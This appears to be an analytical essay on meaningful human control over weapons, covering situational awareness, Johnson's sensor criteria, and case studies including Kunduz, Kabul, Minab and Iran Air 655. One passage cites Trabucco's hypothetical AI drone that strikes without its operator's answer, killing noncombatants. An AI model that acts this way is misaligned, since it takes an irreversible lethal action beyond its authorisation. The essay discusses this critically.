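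In a warship's operations room, one sailor follows the radar contacts, another knows which missiles are ready to fire, and the captain knows what the fleet commander wants. Stanton and colleagues see no reason for all of them to know all of this, because they have different jobs. The team depends on each piece of information reaching whoever needs it at the right time, whether through speech or through habit and procedure. One member can also make up for another's loss of awareness, for example by pointing out a contact that the radar operator has missed.

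On this theory, the F-16 pilot doesn't need to know what is in the legal file, just as the lawyer doesn't need to know how much fuel the aircraft has left. The pilot needs to know where to fly, what to release and when to stop. The pilot's ignorance becomes dangerous when something changes on the ground and nobody passes the news on.

The theory is a good description of how teams work, but it is risky as a standard for control. It counts equipment as part of what is aware, so a headquarters could count as aware of a fact stored in a database even if nobody has read it. Endsley's definition excludes this because it requires comprehension, which a database doesn't have. Control over an attack also requires someone who understands the information and can act on it.

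### Designers, commanders, operators

The people who build a weapon also shape what it does in an attack. In *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco (2023) imagines a near-future Reaper drone with AI on board. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left. When one second remains, the drone fires without an answer, and six noncombatants die.

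Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, expects the public to ask whether the operator had meaningful human control. She thinks this question overlooks the developers, who set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and the campaign planner, who allowed it to strike in remote areas. The wording on a screen can also matter, since an operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be an enemy may react differently from one who reads the equivalent statement that it is 5 per cent likely not to be.

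She also criticises the three demands in Article 36's first paper. She argues that the law already requires adequate information before an attack, so demanding it adds nothing. In her view, requiring a person to start every attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. She accepts that accountability matters, but says it comes after the event and doesn't affect how the weapon behaves.

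Trabucco is right that the operator did not control this strike. The decision that mattered was to let the drone fire without an answer, and an inquiry should find out who made it. Other people also influenced the strike, but none of them knew about the six noncombatants. The developers had never heard of this vehicle, and the planner knew only what sort of area it might be in. Their decisions could limit where and how the drone fired, but could not reveal who was in its way. Trabucco does not claim that the combined judgements from all these stages amount to meaningful human control, so it remains an open question what would.

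Trabucco develops the idea in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), which summarises three longer articles. Her term "embedded human judgment" covers the decisions that people make throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and design the screens. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and they can confine it to an area, a period or a class of target. Operators guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments, observe it as it works, and terminate an engagement that may break the law or depart from the mission. She argues that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone in the chain, and that policy should expect less of them and more of the people involved at earlier stages.

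But each of the operator's tasks requires some awareness. Operators must know what the commander wants in order to guide the weapon, and must recognise that an engagement is going wrong in order to terminate it. The F-16 pilot can stop the strike until the last moment by not pressing the switch, but sees nothing that would be a reason to stop it. Trabucco calls operators the final safeguard, though not the only one, which fits poorly with expecting little of them. If the earlier safeguards have failed, operators can help only if they know something that the others involved did not, or hear from them in time.

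### Command instead of control

Some writers would replace control with command, which armies already use to hold people responsible for actions they don't personally direct. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers operations too fast for anyone to follow or too slow for anyone to stay attentive. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before an operation, commanders would write an "advance control directive" that authorises an autonomous system to act in specified ways. They would prepare with simulations, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones, so they could think through each decision at a human pace.

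Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the phrase differently. They start from mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. They would treat an autonomous machine as such a subordinate. Accountability would rest on the structures of the military unit instead of on one person who watches the machine and can override it. They argue that constant supervision wastes the machine's speed and gives the enemy a communication link to jam.

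Their worked example is a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, chooses a partly hidden route, and orders the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so the vehicle starts the detour without a reply. The commander learns of the detour and approves it when the vehicle is already partway round.

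This is sensible when the aim is to save a life, because waiting in the road would help nobody and the vehicle could still turn back. A strike differs in both respects. If a weapon flagged uncertainty about its target and received no reply, going ahead would be the worst response, because nobody can undo an explosion. An advance directive for weapons would therefore have to treat silence as a refusal. It would also have to anticipate what might change, and commanders can only list the changes they think of.

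Mission command also assumes that subordinates know something the commander does not. Commanders leave the details to a lieutenant because the lieutenant can see the bridge and they can't. In the mission Ekelhof describes, the pilot is closest to the target but can see less of it than the staff at headquarters.

### The compound becomes a shelter

Under all these accounts, every relevant fact could be known to someone while nobody understood the attack as a whole. Article 36 rules this out by requiring that the information "coalesce" into an informed judgement. The mission Ekelhof describes meets this requirement, because the commander who approves the target knows what the strike is for, which bombs suit it and what surrounds the compound. So the person who brings the information together need not be the pilot.

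But in the same 2016 paper, Article 36 warns that information about the context becomes less accurate and less relevant with time. It also expects the judgement to lead to the choice to activate the weapon, whereas in Ekelhof's mission hours may pass between the commander's approval and the pilot's release. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), written for officials who review new weapons, asks whether circumstances could change in ways that would make using force illegal, what the system can report back, and whether a commander could still deactivate it. These questions apply equally to an F-16 on its way to a target.

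Suppose the garrison leaves the compound after the briefing and families move in to shelter from the fighting. The coordinates are still correct and the aircraft's computer is working, so the bombs will land where the planners intended. But the pilot has no way to know from the cockpit that the target is now unlawful.

People other than the pilot could notice that civilians are near the target. An analyst might see cars and children on the last drone footage before the cloud closed in, an aid agency might telephone the headquarters, or a patrol might hear from villagers. None of these people can stop the bombs, but the pilot can, and so can an officer with authority over the mission and a radio link to the aircraft. Whoever notices the civilians has to reach the pilot or that officer before the bombs are released.

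If the message arrives, the pilot turns back after hearing a single word. The pilot still knows almost nothing about the compound, but the strike is under control because a person who understands what has changed can stop it. If somebody notices the change but the message gets lost, the organisation has the decisive fact but cannot use it. If nobody is watching, even a good radio doesn't help, because there is no fact to pass on.

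The pilot's freedom to strike without asking makes this worse. The headquarters grants that freedom because it expects few civilian casualties, but a request for approval would have given it a last chance to tell the pilot that its estimate was out of date. In the shelter case, the low estimate therefore removes a check that could have caught the error.

The law seems to allow one person to notice and another to act. Unlike the duty to verify, the First Additional Protocol's rule on cancelling an attack does not specify who must act. The attack must stop "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. A pilot who sees the families through a gap in the cloud must break off, and an officer who learns of them by telephone must call the pilot back. But the rule applies only once the change has become apparent to someone, so it gives the families little protection if nobody is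 still watching.

### What the analyst saw at Minab

A real attack in 2026 resembles the shelter case, except that the site had changed years earlier. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reports preliminary findings of a US military investigation. According to its two sources, US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school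 had its own entrance, and in December 2025 dozens of people were in its courtyard, apparently playing.

In July, CNN reported that an analyst had recorded that the site now seemed to include a school behind a fence, according to Straight Arrow News' summary, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The note was in one intelligence tool but not in the official database used for the strike list. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds from the same report that the finding never reached the people who made the decisions. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later, a natural priority given that buildings don't move, although the people inside them do change.

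If this is accurate, the US military as a whole held the decisive fact and would count as aware of the school under a theory that treats stored data as awareness, but nobody who approved the strike knew about the school. No one person had both the analyst's knowledge and the commanders' authority, which is the failure that Article 36's condition describes. The evidence is weak, however, because both summaries depend on CNN's unnamed sources and the Pentagon had published no findings by July.

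The same sources describe a second failure. The targeting system flagged some of the Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources said they did so for the sake of "expediency". These commanders may not have known about the school, but they had reason to know that their information was old. The coalescing condition must therefore also require the person who makes the judgement to know how old each piece of information is, and to treat old information as a reason to look again.

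Rechecking information requires staff. Straight Arrow News reports that officials at Central Command had cut a team working to prevent civilian harm from ten people to one, though they later restored a few posts. Whether a larger team would have found the analyst's note is unknown. But an army that relies on distributed awareness has to employ someone to combine what different people know.

### Who takes the blame

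An inquiry into the shelter strike would probably start with the pilot. Article 36 says investigators are likely to begin with the person who activated the weapon, even if the cause turns out to be bad information or a faulty machine. This is reasonable, because pilots can say what they were told in the briefing and what they heard over the radio, but there is a danger that the inquiry will go no further.

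Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, calls this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system, despite having had limited control over it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed whether the system had told a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut, and they received much of the blame. The F-16 pilot's display has the same weakness, because it shows that the aircraft is on course for the coordinates but not what is at them.

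Blaming the pilot for the families' deaths would be unjust. As Devitt notes, people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, and this pilot could not have learned that the families were there. The pilot would deserve blame for ignoring a warning, such as a recall or the sight of tents and lights through a gap in the cloud, or for skipping a radio check that the orders required and that could have provided a warning.

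Clearing the pilot can leave nobody to blame. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, warns that sharing responsibility for autonomous weapons among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates "an accountability void". The Kabul inquiry came close to this when it found a breakdown in the process and blamed no single person. Hepworth and colleagues reply that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. That is true, but a court cannot try a chain of decisions, and holding a unit accountable may mean that no individual in it is held accountable.

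A better approach is to ask what each person in the chain knew, could have found out and could have stopped. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks investigators to establish what those responsible for the Minab strike knew or should have known about the school, before and during the attack. It notes that a serious violation of the laws of war is a crime if committed deliberately or recklessly. A commander who never received the analyst's note was not reckless merely for lacking it, but one who saw a warning that the record was years old and approved the strike anyway to save time may have been.

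Armed forces can make these questions easier to answer by following Trabucco's advice to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. For the F-16 mission, this would mean naming an officer who watches for changes at the compound until the bombs fall and who can reach the pilot. If that officer learned of the families and did nothing, the officer would be to blame. The commander who sent the pilot out would be to blame if nobody had been given the job.

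## What can an operator learn from the sensors?

An officer who watches a compound until an airstrike normally does so on a screen. Drone crews see their targets only on screens, as do most aircrews who attack at night or from high altitude. They see what a camera can pick out from several kilometres away and rely on briefings, radio messages and other people for everything else. Some of the camera's limits can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

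### A narrow view

A digital camera has a fixed number of pixels. The operator can spread them over a wide area and see little detail in each object, or zoom in on one object and lose sight of its surroundings. Suppose a drone's camera produces an image 640 pixels wide, and the operator views an object 5 km away with a one-degree field of view. The image then covers a width of 2 × 5,000 m × tan(0.5°), or about 87 m, and each pixel covers about 0.14 m.

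A view 87 m wide covers a house, its yard and a stretch of road, but not a family walking towards the house from the next street. The operator can zoom out to look for them, but doubling the width of the view halves the number of pixels across each person. Operators can use several drones, as in Kabul, but someone then has to combine the images.

### Counting line pairs

In the 1950s John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, looked for a way to predict whether a soldier could make out a target through a given device. He compared targets with patterns of dark and light stripes. He measured how much detail a device gives by finding the narrowest stripes an observer could tell apart through it and counting how many would fit across the target. One dark stripe and one light stripe make a line pair, or cycle.

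*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the figures that Johnson published in 1958. For a group of observers to have a 50 per cent chance of success, the target must span about 1 line pair for detection, 1.4 for seeing which way it is facing, 4 for recognition (telling a jeep from a tank) and 6.4 for identification (telling one kind of tank from another). Johnson gave all these figures with wide margins, such as 6.4 plus or minus 1.5.

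A digital picture needs at least two pixels for each line pair. In the example above, a vehicle 2.3 m across covers about 17 pixels, or just over 8 line pairs. For a person, such calculations often use a size of 0.75 m, a compromise between height and width. A person therefore covers five to six pixels, or fewer than 3 line pairs.

A later formula, whose general form goes back to a 1974 paper by Johnson and a colleague, turns these counts into probabilities. If r is the number of line pairs across the target divided by the number needed for a 50 per cent chance, the probability of success is r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r. With Johnson's original thresholds, the example gives:

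| Task | Line pairs for a 50% chance | Vehicle, 2.3 m (8.4 line pairs) | Person, 0.75 m (2.75 line pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | Over 99% | 99% |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 96% | 23% |
| Identification | 6.4 | 73% | 7% |

The operator will almost certainly notice that something is there in both cases and will probably know what sort of vehicle it is, but the person will look like little more than a moving blob. A camera with twice as many pixels across would give the person 5.5 line pairs, still below Johnson's threshold for identification.

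These percentages are rough and mostly optimistic. They are calculated for an observer with unlimited time and a camera that loses no detail to blur. They also don't account for clutter, which is other objects in the scene that distract from the target or hide its outline. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which observers needed half a line pair to detect a target in a plain scene but 2.5 in a cluttered one. With the higher figure, the chance of detecting the person in the example falls from 99 per cent to about 58 per cent. A moving target needs only about two thirds as many line pairs as a still one. In the 1990s the US Army adopted somewhat lower thresholds, including 0.75 for detection and 6 for identification, partly because it had begun to measure targets in two dimensions.

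People also differ in how well they recognise what is on a screen. In a 1969 study using letters and numbers, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that the models still mostly leave out such differences. They also mention a researcher who suspected, in 1969, that briefings and assumptions about the target would affect what observers found. If he was right, an operator briefed to expect a bomber may be worse at noticing anything else than the table suggests.

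The bigger limitation is that an operator can reach the top of Johnson's scale without knowing whether the target is military. The scale's lowest step, detection, means seeing that an object is of military significance, so the scale assumes what the operator of a real weapon has to find out. Its highest step is knowing the exact type. The Kabul cell reached it by identifying a white Toyota Corolla, but did not know who was driving. A perfectly sharp picture of a man without a uniform doesn't show whether he is a civilian, because that depends on what he does and whom he works for. Even his actions can be hard to make out. Researchers studying security cameras for buildings are still working on how much detail an observer needs to tell a man aiming a rifle from a man using an axe.

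### Heat, delay and cloud

At night, crews often rely on infrared cameras, which form a picture from the heat objects give off. A warm engine or a human body stands out against cool ground. But the picture has no colour, and a painted sign may disappear because the paint is about as warm as the surface under it. Ordinary window glass blocks most of this radiation, so the operator usually can't see who is inside a car. An operator may therefore be able to count the people in a yard but see none of the signs an aid agency has painted on its roof.

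The picture also arrives late. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to reach the crew, and their commands take as long to get back. Compressing and decoding the video adds to the delay. If the total delay is two seconds, a car driving at 50 km/h is 28 m ahead of where the screen shows it, about a third of the width of the view in the example. The delay hardly matters while the car is parked, but it matters a great deal when a second car is approaching. Compression also blurs the picture, which reduces the number of line pairs.

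If the data link fails, a drone crew sees nothing from the aircraft's sensors. The crew of a piloted aircraft can still see its own sensor picture but can no longer share it or receive maps and warnings over the link.

Thick cloud blocks both ordinary and infrared cameras, which is why the F-16 pilot above the clouds had to rely on a briefing. Radar works through cloud but gives a less detailed picture. Haze and dust are a lesser problem, though the signal weakens with every kilometre it travels through them. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, no model accurately predicts how well observers will detect targets in every kind of bad weather.

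### Kunduz, October 2015

At 2:08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship opened fire on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The hospital belonged to the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The gunship, a large aircraft with cannons and a crew of sensor operators, fired 211 shells in half an hour. Military investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

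U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the night largely from the crew's own recordings. The crew was looking for an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized and Afghan troops planned to retake. An air controller with American special forces on the ground had radioed the building's coordinates. But the gunship had moved into a wider orbit to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates led the camera to an open field. A sensor operator searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 m away, which was the hospital.

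The navigator asked whether this was the right place. The controller said yes about 15 seconds later, after the ground commander had checked with the Afghans. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the compound, and they didn't tell the crew that they couldn't.

In 68 minutes of observation, the crew saw no hostile act. They saw nine people walking between buildings but could not tell whether any were carrying anything. When the navigator reported them, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and the nine were therefore hostile. The controller inferred this from their location, but the crew was watching the wrong compound.

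The crew also came close to finding its mistake. Once the gunship was directly overhead, the sensor operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera settled on the real target, a different building that he thought looked like a prison. He told the crew that he wanted to be certain before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator acknowledged this, but then told the controller that the coordinates led to a field, as they had from the wider orbit.

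The crew asked for a description instead. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital, unlike the intelligence building, had a covered gate on its north side, so the crew decided it had the right place after all. One member later wrote that they had known this "with 100% certainty". The investigators noted that the description fitted a typical Afghan town.

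In Endsley's terms, this was mainly a failure of comprehension. The crew's perception was imperfect, but they saw the people and the buildings well enough, and what they saw was consistent with a hospital. They misunderstood what the place was, so they also wrongly expected the strike to help Afghan troops, which was a failure of projection. The crew's own cameras showed the troops' convoy about 9 km from its objective and not under attack.

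Aiming the camera more accurately at the start would probably have prevented the mistake. But the crew later got an accurate reading and rejected it in favour of a vague description. Longer observation had not helped either, since at least one crew member had watched people come and go at the same site on an earlier mission without realising it was a hospital.

The hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list for almost a year, and MSF had sent its correct coordinates to several headquarters. But the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing or a map of protected sites. Headquarters emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft, but the data link failed and the message never arrived. Nobody checked whether the crew had received it or gave them the location by radio. Nobody outside the aircraft knew the coordinates of the compound it was watching until the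 crew radioed them one minute before firing, and nobody at headquarters plotted them on a map.

MSF staff had laid two of the charity's flags on the roof that afternoon. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* emphasises that there was no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross, "readily visible to the aircrew at night". The investigators thought one might have prevented the strike. That depends on whether it would have shown up on the gunship's sensors, which outsiders can't judge because the military blacked out the passage of the report about how those sensors showed the roof.

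### Kabul, August 2021

The Kunduz crew watched from a single aircraft for about an hour. The Kabul strike cell had eight hours, daylight and as many as six drones, but it still failed at all three of Endsley's levels of situational awareness. Its comprehension failed before its perception, because it had already misunderstood the driver when it missed the children.

The evidence about the children is worse for the cell than the official summary suggests. Said called the child in the footage from two minutes before launch "100 percent not obvious", even to an image analyst. But according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, he later told the *New York Times* that the footage showed six people, two of them children, with nine seconds to go. He thought these children, too, would have been easy to miss. Six people in a small courtyard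 would normally be hard to miss, but the cell could have missed them if everyone was watching the car.

A sharper or wider picture might therefore have saved the children, if someone was looking for them. It would have helped Ahmadi much less. With the camera in the example, a jug 30 cm wide covers about two pixels, or one line pair, so the cell could have detected it but learned little else. A far better camera might have shown a plastic jug in detail, but not whether it held water or something explosive. To tell which, someone had to know that Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation and was taking water home.

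The long observation may have made things worse. Once people think of someone as suspicious, Said explained, they see every later activity "through that lens" (The Hill, *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*). If so, a stop at an office and a bag in the boot weren't independent pieces of evidence, because the cell interpreted each in light of the one before, and eight hours of watching gave it more chances to do this. The airport bombing three days earlier had also put the force on high alert, and Said told reporters that this contributed to the bias (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

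### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone struck three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, one after another on a road in central Gaza, killing seven aid workers. They had just escorted a delivery of food to a warehouse and had coordinated their movements with the Israeli army in advance.

The Israel Defense Forces published the findings of its own inquiry four days later. The drone crew had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks, and then a second gunman. When the cars left the warehouse, a commander assumed the gunmen were in them and belonged to Hamas. The crew thought someone getting into a car was carrying a rifle, but it was probably a bag. The charity's logo was on the roofs of the cars, but the army said the drone's camera could not show it in the dark. The details of the convoy's plan had not reached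 the people who ordered and carried out the strike.

This is a clearer failure of perception than the other two cases, because the crew mistook a bag for a weapon and could not see the logos. A better night camera might have corrected both errors. A cheaper measure on the ground might have done the same. Armies already fit their vehicles with panels that show up in thermal sights, and aid agencies could use something similar.

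But comprehension failed too. Nobody saw the gunmen get into the cars. The commander inferred that they had, and the camera couldn't see through the windows to check. Even if the crew had seen the logos, it might have suspected that gunmen had taken over the cars. Passing on the convoy's plan would have addressed this suspicion better than a sharper picture. The inquiry also found that the strikes on the second and third cars seriously violated the army's own procedures, so poor visibility explains only part of what happened.

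In March 2025, Israeli troops on the ground in Rafah killed 15 rescue and aid workers. When an Israeli inquiry was published the next month, the army said that poor visibility at night had kept the deputy battalion commander from recognising their vehicles as ambulances at first. Video from a dead medic's phone shows the ambulances with their emergency lights flashing. Lights that are obvious to the naked eye can be less noticeable through night-vision equipment, but the explanation also suits the army, and outsiders have no recording of what the commander saw.

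### Do drone crews know more than pilots?

These cases may make drones look worse than they are. A drone can stay over a target for most of a day, while a fighter pilot may have only minutes before fuel runs low and has to fly the aircraft while watching the target. The drone's crew is in no danger, and analysts, lawyers and commanders can also watch its video because it already travels over a network. A pilot overhead is closer to the target but at night sees it on a small screen, with much the same limits on resolution as the drone's crew.

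Kunduz supports this argument, because the gunship was a piloted aircraft. Its crew moved away from the target to protect themselves, which made the sensors less accurate. They also had to keep their fire clear of two helicopters bringing supplies. For more than an hour, no headquarters could check what the crew were looking at. An analyst with the same video and the no-strike list might have recognised the hospital in minutes. A Predator drone was also over the area, but special forces headquarters had sent it to a prison in another part of the city, where they believed the Afghan troops were heading. The drone turned its camera to the hospital only towards the end of the attack.

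More time and more advisers are not enough to prevent a mistaken strike, as the Kabul strike showed. The support teams that operated the drones could add context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A doubt typed into a chat is easy to overlook, and people who start from the same warning are likely to make the same mistake. The sensor operator in Kunduz could speak directly to the rest of his crew, but they still attacked the hospital.

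The best-known comparison of results is from 2013, by Larry Lewis, an analyst who had studied civilian casualties for the US military, and Sarah Holewinski, who then ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict. They wrote that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by piloted aircraft. Others can't check the finding because it came from classified data, which covered about a year. Commanders may also have used drones against different kinds of target. Lewis and Holewinski thought that better training for drone crews could reduce the difference. But the figure makes it hard to claim that watching for longer protects civilians on its own. Individual inquiries can't settle the matter, because militaries mostly investigate the strikes that go wrong.

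A drone crew does have time to look for evidence against its own conclusion. Said recommended that strike teams include someone to play devil's advocate. During the eight hours in Kabul, such a person could have asked what else the jugs might contain and whether anyone could find out whose office the car had stopped at.

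## What do operators understand when they have seconds to decide?

The Kabul strike cell had eight hours, but a crew defending a ship against a missile may have less than a minute and may die if it hesitates. This is the usual argument for letting machines fire by themselves, and even Article 36 accepts some missile defences. But air-defence crews have also shot down airliners and their own side's aircraft. Detailed recordings of one of these shootdowns let investigators compare what the crew believed with what its instruments measured.

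### Counting the seconds

How long a crew has depends on distance and speed:

time to decide = (detection distance − last useful firing distance) ÷ target speed

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, and the crew must fire before it comes within 10 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers those 15 km in 50 seconds. At 900 m/s it takes about 17 seconds.

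A faster target also forces the crew to fire when it is farther away, because it covers more distance while the interceptor is in flight. Suppose the interceptor averages 900 m/s and must hit the target at least 7.5 km from the ship. The interceptor takes just over eight seconds to fly that far. The slower target covers 2.5 km in that time, so the crew can wait until it is 10 km away. The faster target covers 7.5 km, so the crew must fire when it is 15 km away, which leaves them only 11 seconds to decide.

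In this time the crew has to notice the new track, the radar system's record of a moving object, and confirm it is real. They have to identify the object from its speed, height and course, and from the code its transponder sends when the ship queries it, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). If the object could be an aircraft, someone should warn it by radio and wait for an answer. Someone also has to check the rules of engagement, decide and launch. Fifty seconds is barely enough for all this, and 11 seconds is far too short unless a machine does most of the work or people have done it beforehand.

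*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) gives response times of about six seconds, from detecting a target to engaging it, for several short-range systems in automatic mode. A commander who wants people to examine each target has to give them more time. The crew can gain time by detecting targets further away, or by firing later and accepting more risk. It can also settle some questions in advance, such as whether any civilian aircraft could be in the area.

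### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. By the formula, the cruiser's crew had plenty of time. Its radar detected the airliner 87 km away, just after takeoff from Bandar Abbas, and Captain Will Rogers fired about seven minutes later, when the airliner was about 18 km away.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that recorded the radar data and the buttons its operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could therefore compare what the crew reported and remembered with the recordings. The table draws on the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

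| | What the crew reported or believed | What the recordings and other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An F-14 fighter, because of a military IFF code | An airliner sending only a code of the civilian type |
| Altitude at launch | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 820 km/h and rising | About 710 km/h and nearly steady |
| Route | Off the centre of the airway and turning to attack | Inside the airway, about 6 km from its centre line |
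| Warnings | Ignored by a hostile pilot | Unanswered, probably because the pilot was not monitoring the distress channel |

The false identity came from a single IFF reply. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The area his equipment queried did not move with the aircraft, so the equipment was still querying the area around the airport when he saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, since the weather that day carried signals unusually far. A sailor also checked the flight schedule but missed the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones, and the flight was late.

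The altitude error is harder to explain. Altitude reports to the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 28 km away. Then one operator began to call out that it was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggests the operator may have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they are sure is happening.

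Bode and Watts give another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number got data on the wrong aircraft. The recordings partly support this. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up the old number and got data on an aircraft about 200 km away, flying at 830 km/h. That is close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner, but this aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so the mix-up would explain the false speed better than the false altitude.

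Whatever caused the error, a glance could have corrected it. The large screens in the control room could not show altitude, but the officer who advised Rogers on air threats had a read-out of it on his console. He passed on the reports without checking the read-out and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

Rogers had much less than seven minutes. He was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had sent loose objects flying around the control room. Fogarty counts three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers first heard of a possible threat to his decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the real window was less than a minute. The formula gives the maximum time a crew can have, and distraction can use up nearly all of it.

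Rogers did not rush to fire. He had told his superiors he would engage at 37 km, but he let the aircraft pass that point without firing. When an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed well, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the crew's mistakes had made the difference. He argued that without them Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left an airfield used by fighters, was heading for his ship during a battle and did not answer warnings. Accurate data could not have proved that it was an airliner, because the radar operators could not tell its size, and military aircraft can use civilian codes and fly in civilian airways. Crist,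 unlike Crowe, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

Crowe's argument defends Rogers but weakens the case for human control. If a crew with perfect data would also have fired, nobody in that control room could have distinguished a fighter from an airliner, the most likely wrong target, in the time available. However well the crew did its job, it would then fail the test of whether it would have held fire on an unlawful target. The decision that mattered would have been the earlier one to fight beneath an airway, close to an airport. Fogarty similarly writes that US naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate".

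A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same airliner and held fire. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was a flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. This suggests that a better-informed judgement was possible. But the airliner was not heading for Sides, which was about 33 km from Vincennes, so waiting was less risky for its captain.

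The crew's false beliefs outlasted the attack. In the first public account, Crowe said that the aircraft had been diving outside its usual corridor, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Without the recordings, an inquiry might have accepted the crew's memories, because several people sincerely shared them. That risk also applies to other shootdowns, where outsiders know less about what the instruments showed.

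### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which operators make each decision to fire, and an automatic mode. In automatic mode, once operators put the battery into "ready" status, it can fire without further action from them, and they have only a few seconds to stop it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew in all. Bode and Watts reconstruct both losses, drawing on official reviews and the work of John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has studied Patriot for many years.

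The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. Other factors it listed were the condition of the Tornado's IFF equipment, the battery crew's training and the fact that the battery was working on its own.

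Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misreported accurate data, the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification. They needed to know that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, since reading the screen more carefully would not have saved the Tornado. The Army had known about the fault before the war, but it treated it as a software problem that it would soon fix and did not properly explain it to crews. The second lieutenant who made the decision was 22 and fresh out of training. Britain's defence ministry found that crews had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

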